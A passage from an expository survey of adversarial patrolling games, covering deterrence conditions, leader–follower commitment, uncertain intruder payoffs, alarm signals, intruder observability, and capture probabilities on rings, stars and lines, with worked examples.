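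Lin and colleagues (2013) gave each location its own distribution of attack times, known to both sides, and its own loss if an attack succeeds. An attack can begin at any point during a turn, while the patroller checks at the end of each turn. They compare the patroller to a helicopter that lowers a sonar into the water to look for submarines and has to pull it up before flying on.

They consider two kinds of attacker. A random attacker chooses his location with probabilities the patroller knows, and a strategic attacker chooses the location where he expects to do the most damage. Neither times his attack by watching her. If she visits a location every *k* turns, the time left until her next visit when an attack begins is therefore equally likely to be anything between 0 and *k*. The attack succeeds if it takes no longer than that, so the proportion of attacks that succeed there is

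(1/*k*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*k*</sup> Pr(*T* ≤ *s*) d*s*,

where *T* is the random time an attack takes.

In one of their examples, a tenth of attacks target a location where an attack always takes 2 turns, and the rest target one where it always takes 2.5. A patroller who alternates between the two catches every attacker. If she instead spends two turns at the 2-turn location for every one at the other, she returns to the 2.5-turn location only every three turns. An attack there succeeds if it begins in the first half-turn after her visit, as one in six do, so she misses 15% of all attacks. An intruder who could see her leave that location could attack immediately and would always succeed.

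Lin and colleagues find the best patrol with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a quantity subject to linear constraints. The program tracks how long ago the patroller last visited each location. Against random attackers, the best patrol can be a fixed cycle, because these attackers do not respond to her patrol. Against a strategic attacker, the program minimises the expected loss at the worst location, and the best patrol is often a random mixture of patrols.

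The program grows so quickly that it could be solved only for up to seven locations when all were directly connected, and up to fourteen in a line. Simpler methods usually came within 1% of the best result. In 1,000 simulated cases with six locations in a line and a mixture of fixed and random attack times, a patroller who walked from end to end and back missed, on average, about a fifth more attacks than the best patrol, whether the attackers were random or strategic.

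## How do the payoffs decide whether and where an intruder attacks?

An intruder who knows his chance of capture still has to decide whether the attempt is worth it. Suppose a target is worth *v* to him, capture costs him the penalty ε, and the patroller would catch him with probability *P*. An attack then gives him, on average,

(1 − *P*)*v* − *P*ε.

Staying out gives him 0, so he has no reason to attack if this average is zero or less. Rearranging gives

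*P* ≥ *v*/(*v* + ε).

The intruder stays out only if this deterrence condition holds for every target and every moment at which he could enter. Basilico and colleagues first check whether any patrol meets it. If one does, the search can stop, because the patroller keeps every target and cannot do better.

The chance of capture needed to deter an intruder depends only on the ratio of the penalty for being caught to the value of a successful attack. If the two are equal, an even chance of capture is enough. If the penalty is a ninth of the value, the patroller has to catch nine intruders in ten. With no penalty, only certain capture deters an intruder.

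### When does he stay away?

On the same line A–X–B, with windows of four turns, the patroller cannot remember which end she came from, so she tosses a fair coin at X and catches an intruder with probability 3/4. If both targets are worth 1 to both players, an attack gives the intruder 1/4 − 3ε/4 on average, where ε is his penalty for being caught. This reaches zero at ε = 1/3. If ε is lower, he attacks and the patroller keeps 2 − 1/4 = 1.75 on average. If ε is 1/3 or higher, he stays out and she keeps 2.

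With the capture probabilities unchanged, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 gains the patroller nothing, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.34 gains her as much as catching every intruder would.

A patrol can fail to deter an intruder because of a single weak moment. In the three-room museum, the guard who moved every turn had a capture probability of 1/2 in the room she was leaving and 3/4 in the others, while the guard who chose evenly among all three had 5/9 everywhere. If each room is worth 1 to the thief and the penalty for being caught is 0.9, a guard needs a capture probability of about 0.53 in every room to deter him. The second guard meets this threshold. The first has a higher average over the three rooms but doesn't deter him, because he can wait and enter the room she is leaving.

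The condition also shows where a patroller can accept a lower capture probability. In the earlier example of unequal values on the line, A is worth 3 to her and 5 to the intruder, B is worth 2 to her and 1 to him, and ε = 1. To deter him, she needs a capture probability of 5/6 at A but only 1/2 at B. The fair coin gives 3/4 at both, so he attacks A and she keeps 4.25 on average. If she turns towards A with probability 0.65 instead, she catches him with probability 0.88 at A and 0.58 at B, so he stays out and she keeps all 5. A planner who judged patrols by their lowest capture probability would have chosen the fair coin, because 3/4 is higher than 0.58.

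When the patroller can't deter the intruder, he chooses the attack with the highest average payoff, even if another is safer. With the same values, if she caught half the intruders at A and never visited B, he would average 2 from attacking A and 1 from attacking B. Basilico and colleagues give a larger example in which the intruder attacks a target that the patroller guards and ignores one that she has abandoned.

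Many patrolling games leave out deterrence. In *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2015), for example, a captured attacker gets 0, so he loses nothing by trying. In *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas (2019) let the intruder wait at his target until a uniformed patroller has left. When attacks are short and there are many locations, the uniform cuts her chance of catching him to about a quarter. They suggest that guards wear uniforms to deter attacks, but they leave deterrence to future work and say that earlier patrolling models also lacked it. However, the 2012 game, which they cite, lets the intruder stay out.

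The deterrence condition complicates their explanation. With ten locations and attacks lasting two periods, their formula gives the uniformed patroller a capture probability of about 2.6%, so the penalty would have to be 37 times the target's value to deter an informed intruder. A hidden patroller who spent every other period at a location chosen at random would catch one intruder in ten, so a penalty of nine times the value would be enough. In this model, then, a uniform can deter only people who would otherwise have underestimated the patrol.

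### Why is the game only nearly zero-sum?

The patroller's payoff could not jump from 1.75 to 2 in a zero-sum game. As the penalty rises, the intruder's best payoff falls steadily from 1/4 to 0 and then stays there. If her payoff were the negative of his, it would also change without a jump. It jumps because she gets the same payoff whether he is caught or stays away, while he does not.

In 2009, Basilico and colleagues thought they could treat the game as strictly competitive, meaning that the players' preferences are always opposed, as long as both players ranked the targets in the same order. By 2012, they required equal values for their zero-sum method. This was an improvement, because players who rank the targets in the same order can still prefer the same outcome. Suppose target A is worth 4 to the patroller and 2.1 to the intruder, target B is worth 1 to her and 2 to him, and there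 is no penalty. If an attack on A succeeds half the time, he gains 1.05 on average and she loses 2. If an attack on B always succeeds, he gains 2 and she loses 1. Both players therefore prefer the attack on B, even though both rank A first.

*Patrol Security Game* (2024) keeps the attacker's penalty for being caught and makes the game zero-sum by setting the defender's payoff to the negative of his. She therefore gains when he is penalized, which brings back the bonus for capture that Basilico and colleagues rejected. This bonus can't tempt her to invite attacks, because an attacker who is free to stay out will attack only if he expects to gain, and she then expects to lose the same amount. The drawback is that her payoff no longer measures only what she preserves.

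Some results depend on the zero-sum structure. *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2015) proves that the patroller always has an optimal strategy. The proof still works if some targets matter more than others, but it does not cover games in which the two players weigh the targets differently.

### What does it cost to assume equal values?

Suppose a museum has two rooms, A and B, joined by a door, and a theft takes one turn. Each turn the guard chooses A with probability *p* and B otherwise, whichever room she is in. A is worth 4 to her and B is worth 1. The thief gains 2 from robbing either room, and the penalty for being caught is negligible.

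If she assumes that he shares her values, she will try to make her average loss the same whichever place he attacks. She loses an average of 4(1 − *p*) from an attack on A and *p* from an attack on B, so she chooses *p* = 4/5. By his own values, the thief gets an average of 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 from A and 2 × 4/5 = 1.6 from B. He therefore attacks B, and she keeps an average of 5 − 0.8 = 4.2.

If she knows his true values, she can choose *p* = 1/2, which makes an attack on either room worth 1 to him. If he breaks the tie by attacking B, she keeps 4.5. Her mistaken plan left her with 0.3 less because it guarded A more heavily than was needed to send him to B.

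But the better plan is also more fragile, because the intruder attacks B only if A is worth at most *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much to him as B, assuming he attacks B in a tie.

| Chance of choosing A | She keeps, if he attacks B | She keeps, if he attacks A | He attacks B if A is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 1 × B |
| 0.51 | 4.49 | 3.04 | 1.04 × B |
| 2/3 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 2 × B |
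| 0.80 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4 × B |

If she chooses *p* = 0.51 and A is worth 2.1 to him instead of 2, he attacks A and she keeps 3.04. The zero-sum plan gives her 4.2 whatever he values, so a 5% error about one of his values loses her 1.16, far more than the 0.3 she hoped to gain. By using the zero-sum plan, she gives up that possible gain to protect herself against such errors.

### Why does commitment never hurt the patroller?

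If the guard in the same museum cannot commit to a plan, she still chooses each room half the time in the Nash equilibrium, but the thief now attacks A with probability 1/5 and B with probability 4/5. She keeps 4.2 on average, compared with 4.5 when she commits to the same patrol.

The thief has to attack A sometimes, because if he always attacked B, the patroller would move to B permanently, and he would then switch to A. But once she has committed to a strategy, she can't change it in response to his attacks, so he can attack B every time.

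By committing to a strategy, the patroller can do at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. If she commits to her equilibrium strategy, the intruder's equilibrium strategy is still a best response, and he switches to another best response only if she prefers it. She may do better by committing to a different strategy. Basilico and colleagues extended this result to patrolling games in which her strategy depends on a fixed number of past moves.

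The argument assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) also considered followers who may break ties differently. The leader's possible payoffs then form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in games without special coincidences among the payoffs. They proved that this interval is at least as good for the leader as the set of her Nash payoffs.

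In 2009, Basilico and colleagues described this as proof that the worst leader–follower equilibrium is never worse for the leader than the best Nash equilibrium. That is too strong if the follower can break ties as he likes. Suppose a museum can guard neither of its two rooms, and the thief values both equally but the museum does not. He may rob either room whether or not the museum commits to a strategy, so the museum's worst case with commitment is worse than its best case without it. Their own theorem still holds because their definition breaks ties in the patroller's favour.

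Commitment also assumes that the intruder learns her strategy. If he doesn't, she might have done better with a Nash strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) examines this problem for games in which each guard covers a set of targets. If a guard who can cover a set can also cover any smaller part of it, every leader–follower strategy is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can use it whether or not the attacker is watching. The two-room guard can do this, since her patrol is the same in both equilibria. But a patroller whose route between two targets passes through a third can't leave the third out, so the condition may fail on a graph. If the attacker can hit several targets at once, the leader–follower strategy often isn't a Nash strategy.

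### Who gets the benefit of a tie?

A good patrol often leaves the attacker with equally good options, so it may seem too optimistic to assume that the attacker breaks such ties in the patroller's favor. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) calls ties a "fundamentally recurring situation" and contrasts this usual assumption, which gives a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, with a weak equilibrium, in which the attacker breaks ties against the defender.

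The two-room museum shows why most authors use the strong version. If ties went against the guard, *p* = 1/2 would leave her with 3. She could get 4.49 with *p* = 0.51 and 4.499 with *p* = 0.501, but never 4.5. She could always improve her plan slightly, so the weak equilibrium doesn't exist. In practice the difference is tiny, because a slight change to her patrol makes the intruder strictly prefer B.

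A slight change doesn't always work. On the line A–X–B with the penalty ε exactly 1/3, the intruder is indifferent between attacking either end and staying out. If the patroller biases her coin towards one end, her capture probability at the other falls below 3/4 and he attacks there. She can count on keeping 2 only if the penalty is a little above 1/3. In the borderline case, where his best attack is worth exactly 0, Basilico and colleagues' general method allows him to stay out, but in their zero-sum method he attacks.

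With several defenders, it isn't clear what a favourable tie would be. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) gives an example with two defenders, each responsible for one target. If an attacker is indifferent between the targets, each defender can assume that the other will be attacked and see no reason to pay for protection. In *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) found that tiny changes in the attacker's payoffs can also change the defenders' payoffs dramatically, and constructed approximate equilibria that withstand such changes.

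### What if she doesn't know his values?

The most serious objection to the leader–follower approach is that the patroller has to know what the intruder wants and how much he fears capture. She can't learn this by watching him, the way he can learn her strategy, because he stays out of sight until he attacks.

To deter the intruder, the patroller may need only rough limits on his payoffs. The capture probability she needs rises with the target's value to him and falls with the penalty, so she can assume the highest plausible value and the lowest plausible penalty. A patrol that deters him under these assumptions also deters him at any other payoffs within her limits. If no patrol does, she has to predict where he will attack, and overestimating one room's value to him may lead her to neglect another.

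A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can try to minimise her regret, which is the difference between what she gets and what she could have got had she known them. The survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes ARROW, an algorithm that takes a range for each of the attacker's payoffs and searches for the strategy with the smallest maximum regret.

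In the two-room museum, suppose the guard knows only that A is worth between one and two times as much to the thief as B. If she chooses A with probability 2/3, she keeps 4.33 whatever the exact ratio. With perfect knowledge she could have kept at most 4.5, so her regret is at most 0.17. Her regret can be 0.3 under the zero-sum plan and nearly 1.5 under the even split.

*A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a non-patrolling game in which the defender does not know the attacker's budget. The minimax-regret strategy has a worst-case regret of 3.275, compared with 4.16 to 26.28 for strategies designed for a single budget.

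A Bayesian patroller instead assigns probabilities to different types of intruder, each with his own values and penalty, and maximises her average payoff. Suppose the thief either values both rooms at 2 or shares the guard's values of 4 and 1. The even split leaves her with 4.5 against the first type and 3 against the second, while the zero-sum plan leaves her with 4.2 against both. She should use the even split only if she is more than 80% sure she faces the first type.

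Basilico and colleagues outlined this approach in 2009 but warned that it would be impractical for realistic sites, because the patroller has to consider every combination of responses by the different types, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of types. When every type is strictly competitive with the patroller, which by their test means that it ranks the targets as she does, they suggested solving the game for any one type and ignoring the rest.

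This can go wrong in the two-room museum. Suppose one type values A at 2.1 and B at 2, and another values them at 4 and 1. Solving for the first type gives *p* ≈ 0.51, but the second type would then attack A and leave her with about 3.05. Solving for the second type gives *p* = 0.8, which leaves her with 4.2 against either type.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) deals with games that have many moves and an opponent whose payoffs the leader knows only as ranges. The optimisation problem is about as large as it would be with exact payoffs, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. Basilico and colleagues rejected a formulation of that kind for patrolling in 2012 because no solver at the time could handle whole-number variables together with the products of probabilities in their capture formula.

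A patroller needs none of these methods if she has a fixed route that reaches every target within its detection window. She catches every intruder, so any positive penalty deters attacks, however much intruders value the targets.

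## What can each side see, and how much does it matter?

An intruder can time his attack only if he can see something of the patrol. In the examples so far, he can see the patroller's position but not her next move. Other papers use different assumptions, usually to suit a particular site.

In the 2011 zero-sum game, the intruder knows how the patroller chooses her route but never sees her. In a later version by Alpern and colleagues, she wears a uniform, so he can recognise her, but only when she is at his target. In the 2012 game, he sees her position wherever she is. A Masaryk University group that includes Kůr also lets him see which edge she takes as she sets off.

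The intruder can always ignore what he sees, so extra information never raises the capture probability that the patroller can guarantee. How far it lowers that probability depends on the detection window. On the line A–X–B, where she has to move every turn, the figures are:

| What the intruder sees | Window 2, best patrol | Window 3, best patrol | Window 4, coin at X | Window 4, fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
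| Nothing | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Whether she is at his own target | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Her position | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Her position and her next move | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

With a window of two turns, the patroller gains nothing by hiding her position. The two ends are two moves apart, so she can visit only one of them in time, and an intruder who picks an end at random succeeds at least half the time without seeing anything. The coin limits his chance to one half even if he sees where she is. But if he also sees her next move, he can wait until she turns from X towards B and then enter A. Her two moves take her to B and back to X, so he always succeeds. No patrol prevents this, because he can attack one end when she turns from X towards the other, and if she never visits one of the ends, he can attack there.

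With a window of three turns, the attacker gains from seeing the patroller's position, but not from seeing her next move as well. If he can't see her, she can begin the fixed route at a random point in its four-turn cycle, and he succeeds only if he enters a target as she leaves it. If he can see her, he waits until she is at an end. Her next three moves include only one visit to an end, so she can't protect both ends with a probability above 1/2 each.

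With a window of four turns, the fixed route catches the intruder whatever he sees. A patroller who can reach every target in time doesn't need secrecy. Secrecy matters when she chooses her moves by coin toss, because if the intruder sees her turn away from A, only one later toss can get him caught instead of two.

When edges are long, it is natural to assume that the attacker sees the guard's next move. An attacker who watches a guard set off down a long corridor knows where she will be for the next few minutes, and Kůr and colleagues point out that he gains nothing by delaying his attack after she departs. The assumption is harsher on the guard when the detection window is short, because one turn of foresight covers half of a two-turn window but only a twentieth of a twenty-turn one.

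### A patroller in uniform

In the table, an intruder who sees only his own target does as well as one who sees the patroller wherever she is. She is at an end every other turn, so if she is not at his end on one of those turns, he knows she is at the other. If she is allowed to pause, the two kinds of intruder no longer do equally well.

The idea for the uniformed patroller came from the New York subway of the 1970s, when the city put a uniformed policeman on every train. At least in the first months, he walked back and forth between the ends of the ten-car train. A mugger who struck in an end car as soon as the policeman left would have succeeded even if the mugging took 17 periods, where one period is the time it takes to walk from one car to the next.

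In the game of Alpern and colleagues, the intruder goes to his target and waits for the patroller to visit. He attacks once she has then stayed away for *d* periods in a row. If she comes back sooner, he starts counting again. The patroller is memoryless, and the intruder knows her probabilities.

Suppose an attack on an end of the line takes two periods, including the one in which the intruder sees that the patroller is away. She then has one move to catch him, so she must be at X when he starts. If she always left X at once, he would wait for the second period of her absence, when she would certainly be at the far end. In her best patrol, she therefore stays at X with probability 0.41 and goes to each end with probability 0.29. If the intruder attacks in the first period of her absence, he knows she is at X, and she catches him with probability 0.29. By the second period, the probability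 that she is at X has dropped to 0.59, so his risk is 0.59 × 0.29, or about 0.17. His risk rises to 0.23 in the third period, because she may have come back to X from the far end, so he does best to attack in the second.

An intruder who never saw the patroller would be caught with probability 1/2 under the best patrol, since he might start while she was at his target. One who could see her anywhere on the site would wait until she was at the far end and always succeed. The view from his own target therefore helps him a good deal, but less than a view of the whole site.

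Timing matters less when attacks last longer. For attacks of three or five periods on this line, the coin is the best memoryless patrol, with capture probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4, and the intruder does equally well however long he waits. On a line of five rooms, with attacks of two periods, his best wait is ten periods, but she catches him only slightly less often than if he waits much longer, with probability 0.065 instead of 0.066.

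Alpern and colleagues also tested how much the intruder gains by seeing which door the patroller leaves by. Their site had four rooms in a ring and a fifth in the middle connected to all of them. For attacks lasting two periods, this information reduced the patroller's best capture probability only from 0.1695 to 0.1667. However, that result assumes the patroller knows the intruder can see the door and adjusts her patrol. If she had kept the patrol designed for an intruder who couldn't see it, he could have waited for her to leave for the central room and cut the probability to about 0.13.

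### Alarms that don't say where

In most of these games, the patroller learns of an attack only by reaching its location while it is under way. Suppose instead that each end of the line has an alarm that shows her where the intruder is. She can then wait at X and catch him in one move, even with a window of one turn. If the alarm shows only that an attack has begun, she has to guess which end to visit, and with a window of one or two turns she catches him half the time. With three turns she can visit both ends, so she catches him with either kind of alarm.

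In *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals*, Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti turned this into a general model. An alarm system is a list of possible signals and, for each target, the probability that an attack there sets off each signal. In one of their examples, an attack on any of the four targets sets off the same signal. In another, an attack on a target sets off its usual signal with probability 0.6 and each of four other signals with probability 0.1. The intruder sees the patroller's position before attacking. In the basic model, the alarm never misses an attack and never sounds without one.

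When a signal sounds, the patroller needs a route that reaches as many of the suspected targets as possible, each within its own window. She may have to choose at random among several such routes, because an intruder who knew she always took the same one would attack a target it missed. Once the routes are listed, a linear program finds the best probability for each.

Listing the routes is the hard part. Suppose there are *n* suspected targets, each with a window of *n* turns, and the patroller starts next to all of them. She can reach every target in time only if she visits a new one on every move. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. On general graphs, even getting arbitrarily close to her best payoff is NP-hard.

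The problem remains hard on trees, which are graphs without loops. The 2015 preprint of *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* proves this with a star whose branches have different lengths and two targets each. The patroller must decide which branches to finish in one trip and which to visit twice, and the windows are so tight that she succeeds only if the two groups of branches have equal total length. Splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums is a known hard problem. On a line or a ring, by contrast, the targets she can cover depend only on how far she goes in each direction, so there are few possibilities to check. In tests on graphs designed to be difficult, the exact method became too slow beyond about 16 targets.

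### When is it best to stand still?

With such an alarm, the patroller should not patrol but stay at the vertex from which she can respond best, moving only after a signal. Once a signal comes, her prospects depend only on the signal and on where she is standing. If she walks about, an intruder who can see her will wait until she reaches the vertex from which she responds worst, so leaving the best vertex can never help her.

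The argument holds only if an attack on any target sets off a signal, the alarm neither misses attacks nor sounds falsely, and the intruder can see the patroller. If two targets are too far apart for her to protect both, an intruder who knows she is at one can attack the other. If he doesn't know where she is, she can choose between them at random and catch him half the time.

Real alarms miss some attacks. Suppose all targets are equally valuable and the alarm misses a proportion *α* of attacks. Let *C*<sub>1</sub> be the capture probability with a perfect alarm from the best vertex, and *C*<sub>2</sub> the probability from the second best. Standing still at the best vertex guarantees (1 − *α*)*C*<sub>1</sub>. A patrol that moves has to spend some time at another vertex, where it can guarantee no more than *C*<sub>2</sub>. Standing still is therefore best whenever

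(1 − *α*)*C*<sub>1</sub> > *C*<sub>2</sub>.

Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti give an example in which a patroller waiting at the best vertex stops every attack and one waiting at the second best stops half, so standing still remains best until the alarm misses half of all attacks. In a model based on the Expo 2015 site in Milan, standing still remained best when the alarm missed up to 30% of attacks.

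These examples show that standing still can remain the best strategy when the alarm is unreliable, but often doesn't. On the line A–X–B with windows of four turns, the fixed route catches every intruder without any alarm. A patroller who stands at X and relies on an alarm that misses one attack in ten catches only nine in ten, and fewer with a worse alarm. De Nittis and Gatti report the general result that standing still can be arbitrarily inefficient when alarms miss attacks.

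False alarms remain an open problem in this model. A patroller who responds to every alarm can be away from her post when a real attack begins. Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti suggest that she might respond only some of the time, but they leave the analysis to later work.

### Alarms and several attackers

Attackers working as a group can also use an alarm to draw the patroller away from a target. De Nittis and Gatti show this with two targets at opposite ends of a line, each with an exact alarm and a window of four turns. Suppose the ends are four moves apart and the patroller is at one of them. If the group attacks both targets at once, she catches the attacker at her end and reaches the other just in time. If it attacks only the far end, she has to leave immediately or lose that target. Once she has taken one step, a second attacker strikes the end she has left, and she can no longer save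 both. No other starting position guarantees that she can save both.

She may also have to avoid the shortest path to an alarm. In another of their examples, two routes reach the first target in time, but only the longer one keeps her close enough to the second target to save it if an attack begins there while she is on her way to the first.

De Nittis and Gatti give a method that finds the best response in time polynomial in the size of the graph for any fixed number of attackers. The time grows exponentially with the number of attackers, and the problem is NP-hard when that number can vary, even if they must all strike at once.

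### How much could a real intruder know?

Diaz Alvarenga objected that a real intruder can rarely watch for long enough, but sometimes he doesn't need to. Alpern and colleagues studied a star-shaped site where an attack takes two periods. They found that waiting for the second period of the patroller's absence is best against every memoryless patrol that turns back at the ends and treats them alike. To do this, the intruder only needs to see his own target and time how long the patroller has been away.

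Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, measured what an intruder can learn in a limited time. They simulated teams of 1 to 12 robots on three maps, using four patrol methods, and recorded 50 one-hour patrols for each combination. They then replayed the recordings to a program that had to choose one place and one moment to attack. An attack succeeded if no robot visited the place for 30, 90 or 180 seconds.

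The program received every robot's position and the time since each place was last visited, but at first it had no information about the patrol method. After each observation, it waited for the length of an attack and checked which places a robot had visited in that time. The results showed which attacks would have worked, and the program used them to train a small neural network. It could attack only after spending at least half the available time learning.

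Ward and colleagues compared it with four other intruders. One attacked at random, one struck the first place it saw a robot leave, and one used an earlier learning method. The last knew the future, including the random choices that the robots had yet to make. Their average success rates were:

| Time available | Random | Strikes as a robot leaves | Earlier learner | New learner | Knows the future |
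|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 53% | 37% | 47% | 60% | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 53% | 37% | 51% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 52% | 38% | 56% | 76% | 97% |

An hour of watching therefore helped a good deal, and even after five minutes the new learner did better than guessing. In a patrolling game, however, even the best-informed intruder knows only the probabilities of the patroller's later moves, so the gap between the new learner and the last column does not measure the effect of assuming an informed intruder. A fairer comparison would have used an intruder who knew only those probabilities.

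More robots and longer attacks both helped the defence. The new learner succeeded 91% of the time against one robot and 44% against twelve, and its success fell from 88% for 30-second attacks to 49% for 180-second ones. It did best, at 74%, against robots that chose their next destination at random, because they sometimes left large areas empty for a long time. It succeeded 64% of the time against robots that bid for places to visit. But the intruder who struck as a robot left did much better against the bidding robots (57%) than against the random ones (25%), which often turned straight back. None of the four patrol methods was designed to stop an intruder, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a patrol from a game-theoretic model would have done.

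Ward and colleagues repeated the test with 25 recordings, each 20 minutes long, of three real robots moving at random around an office. For 90-second attacks, the new learner succeeded 84% of the time and the random intruder 72%. For 30-second attacks, striking as a robot left succeeded every time, and the learner succeeded 92% of the time. With so few recordings, small differences may be due to chance.

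The learning intruder is unrealistic in other ways. It sees the whole site without anyone noticing, which most burglars can't do. It also treats a failed attack as no worse than staying away, so the test can't show whether a patrol would deter it.

An attacker who sees every move a patroller makes may still not know what determines those moves. *Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) studies a patrol drone that has to return to base to recharge, and an attacker who sees the drone's position but not its remaining charge. In simulations on a grid of 25 cells, a simple hand-written patrol stopped no attacks when the battery allowed 12 moves or fewer, and about 70% when it allowed 28 or more. When two learning programs trained against each other as drone and attacker, the share of attacks stopped fell from 25% in the first half of training to 9% in the second. Mareddy attributes part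 of this fall to a battery too small for any useful defence. These results concern battery size and the training method, and do not show how much the drone gains by hiding its charge.

If a patroller doesn't know what the intruder can see, planning for the worst case does not always help her choose a patrol. With a window of two turns on the line A–X–B, every patrol fails against an intruder who sees her next move, so the worst case is the same for all of them. But against an intruder who sees only her position, the coin-toss patrol stops half the attacks and the fixed route stops none.

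With a detection window of three turns, a patroller who follows the fixed route from a random starting point catches three-quarters of intruders who can't see her and none of those who can. If she tosses a coin to choose each move instead, she catches five-eighths of those who can't see her and half of those who can. The fixed route is better only if she is more than 80% sure that nobody is watching.

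## How well can a hidden patroller do when only interception counts?

An intruder who cannot see the patrol cannot wait for a good moment to attack, which makes the patroller's problem much easier to analyse. Alpern and colleagues modelled this case as a game in their 2011 paper and found exact formulas for several layouts.

Their game takes place on a graph with *n* vertices, all of them targets, during a shift of *T* turns. The patroller picks a walk, and on each turn she moves to a neighbouring vertex or stays where she is. The intruder picks a vertex and *m* consecutive turns within the shift. The patroller gets 1 if her walk visits that vertex on any of those turns and 0 otherwise, so the value of the game, *V*, is the highest capture probability she can guarantee.

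The game has two versions. In the one-off game, the patroller can start and finish anywhere. In the periodic game, the shift repeats, so her last vertex must be adjacent to her first or the same, and an attack can run from the end of one shift into the start of the next.

The 2012 game leaves out the values of the targets, the penalty for capture, and the option of not attacking. Alpern and colleagues defend the last omission by asking why anyone would patrol if nobody were going to attack. They also note that the game can serve as one part of a larger game about deterrence. When all targets are equally valuable, an intruder who attacks chooses wherever capture is least likely, so the patrol that makes the lowest capture probability as high as possible both limits the damage and has the best chance of keeping him away. He stays out if *V* is high enough to meet the deterrence condition. This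 reasoning does not hold when the targets have different values.

### A ring of rooms

The simplest case, which has a short proof, is a ring of *n* rooms with *m* at most *n*. The patroller starts in each room with probability 1/*n* and walks around the ring in one direction for the whole shift.

During the *m* turns of any attack, the patroller visits *m* different rooms in a row. Because her starting room was random, this sequence is equally likely to begin at any of the *n* rooms, and exactly *m* of the *n* possible sequences include the intruder's target. She therefore catches him with probability *m*/*n*, whichever room and time he chose.

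The intruder can prevent her from doing better than *m*/*n*. He fixes the *m* turns in advance and picks a room at random. Whatever walk she chooses, she visits at most *m* different rooms during those turns, so she visits his room with probability at most *m*/*n*. Since she can also guarantee *m*/*n*, *V* = *m*/*n*.

This is why, in the three-room museum, a guard who started in a random room and walked the fixed circuit caught two in three of the thieves who couldn't see the guard.

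The intruder's half of the proof doesn't use the shape of the ring, so *m*/*n* is an upper limit on every graph. The lower limit is 1/*n*, which the patroller gets by picking a vertex at random and waiting there. The patroller's half of the proof needs only a cycle that visits every vertex once, called a Hamiltonian cycle. A building in which every room opens onto every other therefore has the same value as a plain ring. Alpern and colleagues suggest that designers include one such cycle but expect little from adding more corridors afterwards.

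That advice depends on the patroller staying hidden. Suppose there are ten rooms, a theft takes two turns, and the thief can see the guard. If the rooms form a plain ring, he always succeeds by waiting until she is more than two rooms away from his target. Adding doors between every pair of rooms would not help a hidden guard, but it lets this one choose among all ten rooms at random each turn and catch the thief with probability 1 − (9/10)² = 0.19.

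### Other layouts

Alpern and colleagues compare layouts by merging vertices. If two rooms become one room with all the doors of both, the patroller never does worse, because she can still follow each of her old walks and will intercept at least as many attacks.

Pressing a ring of eight rooms flat, so that the three rooms along the top merge with the three below them, gives a line of five rooms. Merging every other room of the same ring into a single lobby gives a star, with four separate wings around the lobby. The patroller can therefore do at least as well on either layout as on the ring, where she catches the intruder with probability *m*/8.

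With a window of four turns this is 1/2, and the intruder can hold her to 1/2 on both layouts. On the line, he attacks a randomly chosen end during four fixed turns. The ends are four moves apart and she can make only three moves in that time, so she cannot visit both. On the star, he attacks one of the four wings at random. She has to cross the lobby between wings, so she can visit at most two of them in time.

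The argument for the star works on any bipartite graph, one whose vertices fall into two groups with edges only between the groups. If the larger group has *b* vertices, the intruder picks one of them at random. The patroller can reach a new vertex in that group at most every other turn, so *V* is at most *m*/(2*b*). When *m* is odd, the intruder must also choose randomly between two starting turns. The patroller achieves this limit if every vertex in one group has an edge to every vertex in the other.

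The table compares four ways to lay out five rooms when an attack takes four turns. The formulas are for the one-off game and apply only when their value is 1 or less.

| Layout | Value | Five rooms, *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, or any graph with a Hamiltonian cycle | *m*/*n* | 4/5 |
| Groups of two and three rooms, with every possible door between the groups | *m*/(2*b*) | 2/3 |
| Star | *m*/(2(*n* − 1)) | 1/2 |
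| Line, if *n* ≤ *m* + 1 | *m*/(2(*n* − 1)) | 1/2 |

On the ring, the patroller deters any attacker whose penalty is at least a quarter of the target's value. On the star or the line, the penalty must be at least the full value.

Alpern and colleagues also use two strategies that are available on any graph. The intruder can choose at random among *I* vertices that are all at least *m* moves apart, and attack during the same fixed turns whichever he picks. No patrol can reach two of them in that time, so *V* is at most 1/*I*. The patroller can choose at random among *C* small patrols that together cover the graph, each of which catches every attack on the vertices it visits. This guarantees her at least 1/*C*, so the game is solved whenever *I* = *C*. For example, on a line of nine vertices with *m* = 4, vertices 1, 5 and 9 are four moves apart, so *I* = 3. A patroller who walks back and forth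 along 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 visits every vertex in that stretch at least once in any four consecutive turns, so *C* = 3 and the value is 1/3.

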